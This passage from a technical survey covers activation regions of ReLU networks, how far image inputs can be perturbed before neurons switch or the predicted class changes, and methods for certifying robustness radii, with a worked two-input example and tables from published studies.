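The direction with the longest step does not necessarily generate the largest set or change the output most. If a hull is built from k independent directions and their opposites, its volume is proportional to the product of k lengths, each the sum of the steps in a direction and its opposite. The volume also depends on the angles between the directions, and nearly parallel directions give a thin hull. In the example, the two longest steps to any vertex are 2.24, towards (1, 2), and 2, towards (0, 2). Together with their opposites, these directions generate a hull with an area of only 1.56. Replacing the direction towards (1, 2) with the horizontal axis, which allows steps of 1 each way, raises the area to 2.5.

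Moving the full distance t(u) along u changes the score by t(u) times its rate of change in that direction. A null-space direction allows the longest possible step but doesn't change the score. The score changes fastest along the loss gradient, but the step is often short, so a slower direction may change the score more overall. In the example, the three downward directions in the table all lower the score by 2, and no admissible perturbation lowers it further. In larger networks, a linear program can find the largest drop in a margin within the region.

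Training strongly affects how much the output can change. Zhang and Wu counted the classes that the network predicted anywhere in the activation region of each of 1,000 MNIST test images, subject to the pixel limits.

| Learning rate | Plain | Batch normalisation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| 0.0001 | 8.77 | 2.62 | 1.05 |

With plain training and the lower learning rate, a region contained almost nine of the ten classes on average, so some admissible perturbations change the predicted class. With dropout, hardly any do, although the farthest points that Zhang and Wu found were about as far from the images as with plain training.

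### Measured pattern changes

Few studies directly measure how the activation pattern changes along different directions, and none of those below measures adversarial, random and data directions side by side.

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) come closest to comparing directions. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons per layer and no biases on MNIST 128 times. They then moved the input around ellipses, sampled about a million points on each, and counted the neurons that switched on or off between neighbouring points. Some ellipses were random, while others passed through three training images.

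Switches were evenly spread along the random ellipses. On the other ellipses, they became much rarer near the training images. They were also rarer on ellipses through three images of the same digit than on those through images of different digits. This suggests steps tend to be longer near training data, but position and direction both change along an ellipse, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

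Novak and colleagues took a 15-layer network that used ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6, and plotted the switching boundaries of its last hidden layer in a plane through three training images. After training, the boundaries had strongly preferred orientations, so how far an input could move within the plane before crossing one depended on the direction.

Zhang and Wu counted the distinct regions within a distance of 0.2 from each of 1,000 test images, along 100 random directions perpendicular to the gradients of all ten logits. Moving in these directions cannot change the logits until a neuron switches. Batch normalisation and the lower learning rate usually gave more regions. However, they compared networks and did not test steps along the logit gradients.

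In the new regions, the gradient of the difference between the two largest logits usually pointed in a direction similar to that in the original region. Switching a few neurons therefore often had little effect on the formula for the output.

*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) compares locations instead of directions. During training, the estimated number of linear regions around data points tended to fall for several epochs (passes through the training data) and then rise. The trend was clearer around training and test data than around random points.

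### Measured class changes

Most studies measure how far an input can move before its class changes. Their results show which directions matter to the output, but they do not directly give admissible steps, because many neurons may switch before the class does.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial and random directions. For each image, they used a gradient-based attack to search for a small perturbation that changed the predicted class. If the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the adversarial perturbation's norm. The table shows the share of successfully attacked test images for which at least one random perturbation also changed the predicted class. For the first three datasets, each network distinguished one pair of classes,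 and the figures are medians over these pairs.

| Dataset | 2 times the norm | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues attribute the difference to the same geometry that makes random admissible steps long. If the decision boundary near an input is a plane, the probability that a random perturbation crosses it falls exponentially with the input dimension.

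However, the measured values don't fit a flat boundary very well. For Fashion-MNIST, with 784 inputs, at least one of 2,000 random perturbations of five times the adversarial norm would cross a flat boundary for fewer than one image in 10,000, but the measured share was 13%. At ten times the norm, at least one would cross it for almost every image, but the measured share was 57%. The boundaries must therefore curve, or the attacks must have missed smaller perturbations for some images. Facets of an activation region are exactly flat, so this problem does not affect the union bound for admissible steps.

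Other studies identify the directions to which classifiers are sensitive. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for directions in which the decision boundary curves strongly near many images. They combined 200 of these into a subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space for CIFAR-10. Noise within this subspace changed the class much more often than noise perpendicular to it. They then projected four kinds of perturbation onto the subspace and measured the fraction of the norm that remained:

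| Perturbation | LeNet network | NiN network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brightness gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The brightness gradient approximates the effect of a small shift of the image. Differences between images overlap with the sensitive subspace even less than random perturbations do. Fawzi and colleagues also found that, in networks trained on ImageNet, a mixture of two images with the same predicted class kept that class about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. Any mixture of inputs from one activation region stays in that region, so these regions of constant class have a different shape.

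In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) measured how class scores change along such curved directions. Moving images further along a strongly curved direction pushed more and more of them into or out of one particular class, largely regardless of the image. They conclude that networks rely on these directions to classify ordinary images, so suppressing them also reduces accuracy.

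Changing very few coordinates is sometimes enough to change a prediction. In an MNIST experiment, *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) found different changes to the same 11 pixels that turned a confident prediction into a confident prediction of any other digit. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured distances to the decision boundary within a subspace of the data's principal components. These distances generally predicted a network's performance on new data better than distances measured in the whole input space.

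In the most recent of these studies, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined how many directions lead to a nearby decision boundary. They searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class, then repeatedly for the smallest one perpendicular to all those already found, until they had 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. After ordinary training, a perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm of 0.25 left only 2% of predictions correct along the first direction and 10% along the tenth. At a norm of 0.5, none were correct along any of the first ten directions. After adversarial training, a perturbation of norm 1 still left 36% correct along the first direction and 74% along the tenth.

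Given these results, the boundary must curve around the input, or boundaries with several classes must lie nearby. If there were only a single flat boundary, the first direction would be its normal, and all directions perpendicular to it would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it.

Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random mixtures of the directions they had found. The average distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions, which suggests that adversarial perturbations fill large connected sets. They left out mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the permitted pixel range. Distant boundary points are more likely to be out of range, so the averages are probably too low. When they measured curvature, they replaced the ReLU with a smooth function, so those results are for networks without activation regions.

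Theoretical results for random networks show that the activation pattern can change before the class does. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that in networks with random weights and layers that narrow towards the output, following the gradient for about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, usually flips the sign of the output. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that one straight step of about this length is enough for random networks with a single, very wide hidden layer. The output changes almost linearly over such distances, even though neurons switch along the way.

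By a rough calculation, about 400 neurons in a network with 35,000 hidden neurons would switch before the class changed. In the model of Bubeck and colleagues, pre-activations, gradient lengths and the length of the step that changes the class are all typically around 1. With 784 inputs, this step changes each pre-activation by about 1/28, which switches roughly 1% of the neurons. The first neuron would switch after roughly a four-hundredth of the distance.

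## From a fixed pattern to a robustness certificate

In large networks, many neurons usually switch before the class changes, but the class can also change before any neuron switches. In the example, the admissible perturbation (0.3, −0.4) changes the class if c = −1. A certificate therefore has to show both that the activation pattern is fixed and that no other class has the highest score under the resulting affine formula.

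### Two distances

Croce and colleagues obtain such a certificate from two distances. The first, d_B, is the distance from the input to the boundary of its activation region, which equals the smallest neuron distance. The second, d_D, is the distance to the decision boundary of the local affine function, calculated as if its formula held everywhere. If mⱼ is the margin of the predicted class over a rival class j, and ∇mⱼ is the gradient of this margin, then

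d_D = minⱼ mⱼ / ‖∇mⱼ‖_q.

This is the neuron distance formula with margins in place of pre-activations. The argument then has four steps:

1. Every perturbation of norm at most d_B is admissible, so the local formula gives the network's true logits throughout this ball.
2. Every perturbation of norm less than d_D leaves all the margins positive under the local formula.
3. A perturbation shorter than both distances therefore can't change the class, and the robust radius is at least the smaller of d_B and d_D.
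4. If d_D ≤ d_B, the nearest tie under the local formula lies inside the ball from step 1. The network itself has a tie there, so the robust radius is exactly d_D.

If d_D is larger than d_B, step 4 fails and we know only that the robust radius is at least d_B.

On its own, d_D does not certify robustness. With c = −1, the input (1.99, 1) is 0.01 away from the facet where z₂₂ switches on. Under the local formula, the decision boundary is 0.25 away, straight down. Beyond the facet, however, the score is 4x₂ − 2x₁ + 1, which reaches zero at (2.16, 0.83), only 0.17 away in the ℓ∞ norm.

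Limits on pixel values can only increase the robust radius, because they rule out some perturbations. Croce and colleagues account for these limits by measuring the distance to the nearest permitted point of each hyperplane. This distance has no closed formula, but they can compute it with a one-dimensional convex optimisation. They first sort the hyperplanes by ordinary distance, which is never larger than the constrained distance, and then compute the constrained distances in that order. They can stop once the smallest constrained distance found is below the next ordinary distance. Including the limits raised their lower bounds by 20% on average.

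A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network that is confidently wrong about an input may be certifiably wrong about the whole neighbourhood around it. Published results therefore usually give the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certificate reaches a stated radius.

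### Both cases in the example

With c = −1, the score inside the region is 1 + 4δ₂. Its gradient is (0, 4), which has norm 4 in all three norms, so d_D is 0.25. Because this is less than d_B = 0.5, the robust radius is exactly 0.25, and the perturbation (0, −0.25) attains it. The attack in the first section gave only an upper bound of 0.5 on the ℓ₂ radius.

With c = 1, the score inside the region is 3 + 4δ₂, so d_D is 0.75 and the certificate is d_B = 0.5. To find the true radius, we have to look outside the region. The score 2h₂₁ − h₂₂ + 1 reaches zero when h₂₂ = 1 + 2h₂₁. Near the region, z₂₁ is 2x₂ − 1 and z₂₂ is 2x₁ − 4. The smallest ℓ₂ perturbation that meets the condition is (1.5, −0.5), which raises x₁ to 2.5, making h₂₂ equal to 1, and lowers x₂ to 0.5, making h₂₁ zero. No other activation pattern allows a closer class change, so the true radius is √2.5, or about 1.58, more than three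 times the certified radius.

The first case applies when c ≤ 0. At c = 0, the robust radius is exactly 0.5. For any positive c, the true ℓ₂ radius is above 1.1 and grows without limit as c increases, but the certificate stays at 0.5. Therefore, no constant factor bounds how much the certificate underestimates the radius.

### Why the bound is loose

The bound d_B extends only to the first point where a neuron switches, whatever effect the switch has. In the example, this switch helps keep the class unchanged. As the input moves straight down from x₀, the score falls from 3 to 1, and then z₂₁ switches off and can no longer lower it. The local formula gives a score of zero at δ₂ = −0.75, but the actual score there is still 1. It can fall further only if z₂₂ switches on.

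In a larger network, each neuron usually contributes little to the logits, so one switch rarely changes the class. By the rough calculation in the previous section, about 400 of 35,000 neurons would switch before the class changed, but a single-region certificate cannot extend past the first switch.

Within one region, the nearest class change is easy to find. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* expresses this through the Euclidean distance degree, the number of candidates for the nearest point on a boundary, counting complex solutions. For a ReLU network, the degree is 1 on every region because the boundary there is flat. Combining the pieces is harder because the nearest point can jump from one piece to another or lie where two pieces meet. In the example with c = 1, it lies at (2.5, 0.5), where the decision boundary bends.

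Some looseness is unavoidable for any fast method. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the ℓ₁ robust radius within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons.

### Searching the region for a class change

The same inequalities can also give an upper estimate of the robust radius. Bastani and colleagues search the activation region for the closest input that the network assigns to another class. For a rival class j and the ℓ∞ norm, they minimise t subject to

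- sᵢ(zᵢ + aᵢ·δ) ≥ 0 for every neuron i,
- the logit of j being at least as large as every other logit,
- −t ≤ δₖ ≤ t for every input k.

The logits are affine in δ within the region, so this is a linear program. Any solution actually changes the predicted class, so the robust radius is at most t. The program doesn't search outside the region, where a closer class change may exist.

The table compares the two approaches in the ℓ∞ norm.

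| Input and constant | d_B | d_D | Certified radius | Linear program | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), c = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1), c = 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | no solution | 1.5 |
| (1.99, 1), c = −1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With c = 1, the program has no solution because the score is at least 1 everywhere in the pentagon. This proves that no admissible perturbation changes the class, so the whole pentagon is a certified set, including the vertex (1, 2), which is 2.24 away in the ℓ₂ norm. It gives no estimate of the robust radius because it does not cover inputs outside the pentagon. With more than two classes, such a proof requires the program to have no solution for any rival class. Bastani and colleagues tested only the class with the second-highest logit, which is enough for an upper estimate but not for a certificate.

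In 2016 they applied the program to a version of LeNet with ReLUs that classified 99.08% of the MNIST test images correctly. They counted the images whose class they could change by altering each pixel by at most 20 of 255 grey levels. The linear program succeeded for 7.15% of the images. An attack based on the optimiser L-BFGS, which could search outside the region, succeeded for 1.32%, and the fast gradient sign method succeeded for one image in 10,000. On a 23-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the linear program succeeded for 61.5% of the images, with an average change of 2.82 grey levels. The linear program took about 1.5 seconds per image for LeNet and 10 to 15 seconds for the larger network.

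These percentages are lower bounds on how many images are vulnerable, and they depend on the search method. Bastani and colleagues trained LeNet further on the perturbed images that L-BFGS had found. After two rounds, L-BFGS succeeded on only 0.99% of the images, fewer than before, but the linear program still succeeded on 6.97%, so the network had mainly learned to resist L-BFGS.

### The simplex certificate

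Singla and Feizi derived the same lower bound, the smaller of d_B and d_D, for the ℓ₂ norm. They called it the simplex certificate, although an activation region need not be a simplex. They used it only as a lower bound and did not mention that it is exact when d_D is the smaller distance.

They compared the simplex certificate with a second bound that works only for networks with one hidden layer. This bound considers every possible activation pattern of that layer and also allows neurons to be partly on. It computes the margin at the input using each pattern's formula, then divides the smallest margin by an upper limit on the length of the gradient. The minimum includes patterns that no input produces, which can make the bound very small. In a test where a network with 1,024 hidden neurons separated digits above 5 from digits below 5, the simplex certificate was larger for every image.

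The main advantage of the simplex certificate is speed. The table gives the computing times in seconds that Singla and Feizi reported in 2019. Fast-Lin and CROWN-Ada allow neurons to switch. Their times come from the papers that introduced them, so the hardware may differ.

| Network | Simplex certificate | Fast-Lin | CROWN-Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 neurons | 0.0037 | 0.732 | 1.260 |
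| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 neurons | 0.0063 | 1.790 | 3.520 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 neurons | 0.0387 | 12.70 | 20.70 |

### All norms at once

A robustness certificate in one norm may guarantee little in another. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) reports results for an MNIST network trained for certified robustness in the ℓ∞ norm. The network was correct and certifiably robust to perturbations of ℓ∞ norm up to 0.1 on 95.6% of the test images examined. Croce and Hein could not certify any of the images against perturbations of ℓ₂ norm up to 0.3, although their attacks failed on 97.2% of them.

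With a single activation region, two norms are enough to cover all those between them. The admissible perturbations that keep the class form a convex set, because they satisfy the linear inequalities of the region and of the margins. If this set contains an ℓ₁ ball of radius ρ₁ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ∞, it also contains the convex hull of the two balls. When neither ball contains the other, Croce and Hein show that the largest ℓₚ ball inside this hull has radius

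ρ₁ / (ρ₁/ρ∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ρ₁/ρ∞. If the ratio is a whole number, the ℓ₂ radius is simply √(ρ₁ρ∞).

For instance, suppose ρ₁ = 1 and ρ∞ = 0.1 for an image with 784 pixels. The hull then contains an ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.316, while the largest ℓ₂ ball inside the union of the two balls has radius 0.105. The advantage grows with the number of inputs, and for 784 inputs it is at most a factor of about 3.8.

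This argument does not apply to certificates that allow neurons to switch. The perturbations that keep the class then need not form a convex set, so a perturbation that changes the class may lie in the hull but outside both balls.

For a certificate in one norm, it is better to calculate d_B and d_D directly in that norm, since the result is never smaller than the bound from the hull. Croce and Hein's formula is more useful in training, where increasing two radii improves the guarantee for all the norms between them.

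### How often the certificate is exact

Croce and colleagues counted the test images for which d_D was at most d_B, since the exact ℓ₂ robust radius is known for these images. They used fully connected networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, in either one or ten layers, and a convolutional network. They trained each network once normally and once with a penalty for small d_B and d_D.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
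|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| MNIST | ten hidden layers | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| MNIST | convolutional | 0% | 0% |
| German traffic signs | one hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| German traffic signs | ten hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| German traffic signs | convolutional | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | one hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ten hidden layers | 0.04% | 9.90% |
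| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 0% | 0.09% |

After ordinary training, the exact case hardly ever occurred. The penalty made it more common for traffic signs but had little effect on MNIST. The penalty also made almost no difference for the convolutional networks, possibly because they have several times as many neurons, any of which could be the first to switch.

For the fully connected networks trained with the penalty, Croce and colleagues also compared their method's average certified ℓ₂ radius with that of Wong and Kolter's method, which allows neurons to switch. The last column gives the average norm of the smallest class-changing perturbation they knew of, mostly from attacks.

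| Dataset | Hidden layers | Single region | Wong and Kolter | Smallest known class change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| German traffic signs | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| German traffic signs | 10 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

The networks in this comparison were trained to have large regions, so the figures are much more favourable to the single-region certificate than they would be after ordinary training.

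### Comparison with current methods

Many current verifiers use linear relaxation, which replaces the ReLU of each unstable neuron with linear upper and lower bounds. Fast-Lin, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, is an early example, and CROWN is a later one. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) still builds on CROWN.

If we ignore rounding and pixel limits, Fast-Lin and CROWN never certify a smaller radius than the single-region certificate does. When a ball's radius is less than both d_B and d_D, the bounds on the first layer's pre-activations are exact and show that none of its neurons can switch, so no ReLU in that layer needs replacing. The bounds on the second layer are therefore also exact, and the same holds for all later layers and the margins. Both methods therefore certify the ball, and they can often certify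 larger ones.

Where Croce and colleagues knew the exact radius, it was larger than Wong and Kolter's bound. In the networks with one hidden layer, it was larger by about 0.6% for traffic signs, 7% for Fashion-MNIST and 14% for MNIST. Wong and Kolter's layer-by-layer bounds are the same as Fast-Lin's, so the difference probably comes from the pixel limits, which Croce and colleagues included in their distances.

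After ordinary training, the gap between the methods is very large. The single-region certificate can't be larger than d_B, whose median in the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues was 0.0006 in the ℓ₂ norm. For a different MNIST network, with three layers and 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, Fast-Lin certified an average ℓ₂ radius of 0.44 against one randomly chosen rival class, while attacks needed an average norm of 2.04.

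Lipschitz constants give another simple certificate. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the size of the change in the input. If the margin has this constant and equals m > 0 at an input, it stays positive for every perturbation shorter than m/L. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L, but it is usually larger than necessary.

In the example, the constants for the ℓ₂ norm are √3 for the first layer, √7 for the second and √5 for the output, so their product L is √105, or about 10.2. With c = 1, the score is 3 and the certified radius is 0.29, less than the single-region radius of 0.5. With c = 10, the score is 12 and the certified radius is 1.17, while the single-region radius is still 0.5. A Lipschitz certificate grows with the margin because it remains valid when a neuron switches. On the three-layer MNIST network, even this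 crude calculation certified an average ℓ₂ radius of 0.10, far more than the median d_B in the network of Lee and colleagues.

Brau and colleagues recommend building networks whose layers all have Lipschitz constant 1 and training them to have large margins. A certificate then takes only one evaluation of the network and no gradients. They contrast this with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. Smoothing works with any classifier, but its guarantee is only probabilistic and the many evaluations take a lot of computation.

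### Are the certificates too small to matter?

The numbers for ordinarily trained networks support this objection. Croce and colleagues tested robustness on MNIST at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.3, more than 30 times the largest d_B in Lee and colleagues' network.

Stronger methods may also fail on ordinarily trained networks. Wong and Kolter's method certified no MNIST image at a radius of 0.3 for the ordinarily trained convolutional network, although attacks changed the prediction for only a few per cent of the images. It certified about a third of the images for the network with one hidden layer.

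This certificate is fast to compute, which helps if we need to certify very many inputs or want a quick first check. If the certified radius is already large enough, we can skip the slower methods. This will rarely happen after ordinary training, but in the traffic-sign networks trained with the penalty, the slower method added almost nothing. Both distances are also differentiable almost everywhere, so Croce and colleagues could include them in training.

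Exact radii are useful for testing attacks, because an attack that finds needlessly long perturbations can make a network look more robust than it is. On one of the traffic-sign networks, Croce and colleagues knew the exact radius for over 12,500 of the 12,630 test images. They compared these radii with the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack, at the time one of the strongest. The perturbation it found was at least 10% longer than necessary for 18.5% of the images, and at least 20% longer for 9.1%. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while calculating the exact radii and lower bounds took 1,701 seconds.

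If a certificate is small, one can also search neighbouring regions, using the list of neuron distances to choose which facet to cross first. Checking at most five of these regions raised the average certified radius of the MNIST network with one hidden layer from 0.22 to 0.29.

Finally, the ball may be small even if the certified set is not. Zhang and Wu's class counts for dropout and the higher learning rate imply that almost every region around an MNIST test image contained a single class. No admissible perturbation of an image in such a region changes the prediction, even though the regions extend very far in some directions.

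## Weaker conditions: fixing some neurons, or only the output

Requiring every neuron to keep its state is often stricter than necessary for robustness. In the example with c = 1, the perturbation (0, −0.75) switches off z₂₁ without changing the class. We can relax the requirement by looking only at the output, or by fixing only the few neurons that matter.

### Four sets around an input

For a given input, consider four sets of inputs, namely those that share with it

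- the activation pattern,
- the affine function, so that the same matrix T and vector t give the logits,
- the output, so that every logit has exactly the same value,
- the predicted class.

Only two inclusions hold in general. Inputs with the same pattern also have the same affine function, but the converse can fail because several activation regions may share one affine function, as Alexandr and Montúfar note. The logits determine the class, so inputs with the same output also have the same class. Having the same affine function neither implies nor follows from having the same output, so the four sets do not form a single chain.

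Pairs of inputs to the example network show this for c = 1:

| Pair of inputs | Pattern | Affine function | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1.5, 1) | same | same | same | same |
| (1, 1) and (1, 2) | same | same | different | same |
| (3, 1) and (4, 1) | same | same | different | different |
| (1, 0.25) and (1, −0.5) | different | same | same | same |
| (1, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5) | different | different | same | same |

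Both inclusions are strict. The neuron z₁₁ is on at (1, 0.25) and off at (1, −0.5), but z₂₁ and z₂₂ are off at both inputs, so the score stays at the constant c. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2) have the same class but scores of 3 and 7. The inputs (3, 1) and (4, 1) share the formula 4x₂ − 2x₁ + 3, which is positive at the first and negative at the second.

Of the four sets, only the set of inputs with the same activation pattern as x₀ is always convex. The inputs with the same output as x₀, for example, form a bent line. Inside the activation region, the line is level and runs from (0, 1) to (2, 1). Going left from (0, 1) it descends at 45 degrees, and going right from (2, 1) it climbs, at first with a slope of 1/2. The line never ends, so x₀ can move any distance along it without changing the output, but it has to turn where neurons switch.

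### Perturbations that leave the output unchanged

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, call a perturbation harmless if it leaves the output exactly unchanged. The simplest examples are perturbations in the null space of the first layer's weight matrix. If that layer has n inputs and m < n outputs, the null space usually has n − m dimensions.

The same count applies to convolutional layers, but these rarely have a null space. A first layer that keeps the image's resolution and has more channels than the image has more outputs than inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore varied the stride, the spacing between positions where the convolution is computed, to get first layers with fewer outputs than inputs.

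For a layer with no null space, the least harmful direction is the unit vector that changes the layer's pre-activations least. This vector is the last singular vector of the weight matrix. The table shows the root-mean-square change in the outputs of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images.

| Perturbation | At the smallest size tested | At 32 times that size |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 6.20 | 11.27 |
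| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 5.00 |
| Least harmful | 0.0003 | 0.0105 |
| Harmless | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The changes in the last row are rounding errors.

Looking only at the first layer misses some harmless perturbations. The example network has no null space, and even the horizontal direction, which changes the first layer's pre-activations least, changes them by √2 per unit. Yet a horizontal step of up to 1 from x₀ leaves the score exactly unchanged.

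More generally, an admissible perturbation δ changes the logits by Tδ, where T has one row per class, so the logits stay the same whenever Tδ = 0. With 784 inputs and ten classes, the solutions form a space of at least 774 dimensions, while the null space in the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues is guaranteed to have only 484. Steps in the additional directions must be limited in size, because they change hidden values and may eventually switch a neuron.

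Changing the input to a neuron that is off also has no effect on its output, as long as the neuron stays off. Chen and colleagues prove that a change to a layer's pre-activations leaves its outputs the same if and only if it doesn't change the on neurons' values or switch on any off neurons. With a leaky ReLU, any change to a pre-activation changes the output, because different negative inputs give different outputs.

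### Colliding inputs

Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, study inputs that produce the same outputs at some hidden layer, which they call colliding inputs. Later layers then receive identical values, so the logits are identical too.

For the first hidden layer, x + δ collides with x if

- aᵢ·δ = 0 for every on neuron,
- zᵢ + aᵢ·δ ≤ 0 for every off neuron.

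With d inputs and N₊ on neurons, where N₊ is less than d, the equations leave a subspace of at least d − N₊ dimensions, and the inequalities restrict it to a convex polytope. Inputs that collide at the first layer share the whole activation pattern, so this polytope is a slice through the activation region. For a later layer, the polytope lies in the space of the previous layer's outputs, and the corresponding inputs may lie in many different activation regions.

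In the example, no other input collides with x₀ at the first layer, because z₁₁ and z₁₂ are both on and together determine x₁ and x₂. At (1, −0.5) only z₁₂ is on, and the colliding inputs form a ray that starts at (1.25, −0.25), passes through (1, −0.5) and continues down and to the left. At (−3, 0) the whole first layer is off, so every input in that unbounded activation region collides with (−3, 0) and has a score of 4 + c.

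Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, determine the shape of this set for any ReLU layer. The set is a single point if the weight vectors of the on neurons span the input space, and is almost never a single point otherwise. If some directions remain free, the set is bounded only if moving far enough in any free direction switches on an off neuron, which a linear program can check. They trained an MNIST network with 3,500 first-layer neurons, so that around 784 would be on for a typical image. Test images with fewer than 723 on neurons had unbounded sets, and those with at least 784 had sets containing a single point. Images between these thresholds had either bounded or unbounded sets.

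With few neurons, the colliding images can look completely different. In a network with 100 first-layer neurons, Behrmann and colleagues turned an image of a 3 into a 6, and also into a 4, without changing any first-layer output.

Li, Zhang and Malik searched for collisions by optimisation. For a target image, they looked for inputs that kept the values of the on neurons and made one chosen off neuron as negative as possible, which leads towards a vertex of the polytope. Choosing other neurons gave other vertices. In an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, they found five vertices for a target image of a 7 and classified 2,000 random mixtures of them. The network labelled every mixture a 7, with a confidence of 1.0 to the precision reported. The result was the same when the search began from a different image, although the vertices were then clearly not 7s.

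Results were similar for VGG-16, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, where distances between vertices were 12 to 24% of the average distance between two images in the dataset. However, these collisions are only approximate, and 2,000 correct samples don't prove that the whole polytope has one class. The MNIST network must also have exact collisions, because its 784 inputs and 256 first-layer neurons leave a null space of at least 528 dimensions.

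### Fixing only some neurons

A partial pattern fixes some neurons as on or off and leaves the others free. Fixing fewer neurons never shrinks the set of inputs that follow the pattern, so we want to fix only as many as the guarantee requires.

With c = 1, fixing a single neuron is enough to keep the score positive in the example. The score is 2h₂₁ − h₂₂ + 1, and h₂₁ is never negative. If z₂₂ ≤ 0, then h₂₂ = 0 and the score is at least 1, regardless of the other four neurons' states. The pentagon has an area of 4.625, while the inputs with z₂₂ ≤ 0 cover everything to the left of a bent line. The largest disc around x₀ in this set has a radius of 1, twice the radius certified using the single region. The true robust radius is about 1.58.

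This larger set is not convex. At (2, −1), the first layer outputs 0, 5 and 0, so z₂₂ = 0 + 5 − 0 − 5 = 0. At (3, 5), it outputs 7, 0 and 2, so z₂₂ = 7 + 0 − 2 − 5 = 0. Both inputs satisfy z₂₂ ≤ 0. At their midpoint (2.5, 2), the first layer outputs 3.5, 2.5 and 0, so z₂₂ = 1 and the neuron is on. The midpoint has the same class, with a score of 6, so this partial pattern, which guarantees the class, isn't necessary for it.

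Convexity allowed a linear program, or a test of a few vertices, to cover infinitely many inputs. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) prove that the set of inputs matching a partial pattern is still convex if the pattern also fixes every neuron that feeds into a fixed neuron, directly or through other layers. The proof uses the same layer-by-layer argument as for full patterns.

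In the example, fixing z₂₂ in this way means also fixing the whole first layer, which leaves only z₂₁ free. The pentagon loses its lower edge and becomes a quadrilateral with an area of 5.75. The radius of the largest disc around x₀ grows from 0.5 to 0.71.

Their condition is sufficient but not necessary. The ReLU is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions with positive weights. The inputs at which a convex function is at most zero form a convex set. In z₂₂ = h₁₁ + h₁₂ − h₁₃ − 5, only the negative weight on h₁₃ breaks convexity. If we fix z₁₃ as off and leave z₁₁ and z₁₂ free, the condition z₂₂ ≤ 0 becomes h₁₁ + h₁₂ ≤ 5. Together with x₂ ≤ 3, this amounts to x₁ ≤ 2 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3. Fixing only z₁₃ and z₂₂ therefore gives a convex set that guarantees the class and still contains the disc of radius 1.

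### Searching for sufficient patterns

Gopinath and colleagues start from the full activation pattern of one input and use the verifier Reluplex to check whether that pattern guarantees the class. They then free whole layers, starting with the last, until the guarantee fails. In the layer where it fails, they try to free the neurons one at a time. Because they always free later layers first, the resulting set of inputs is convex. The search needs at most one verifier call per layer plus one per neuron in the widest layer.

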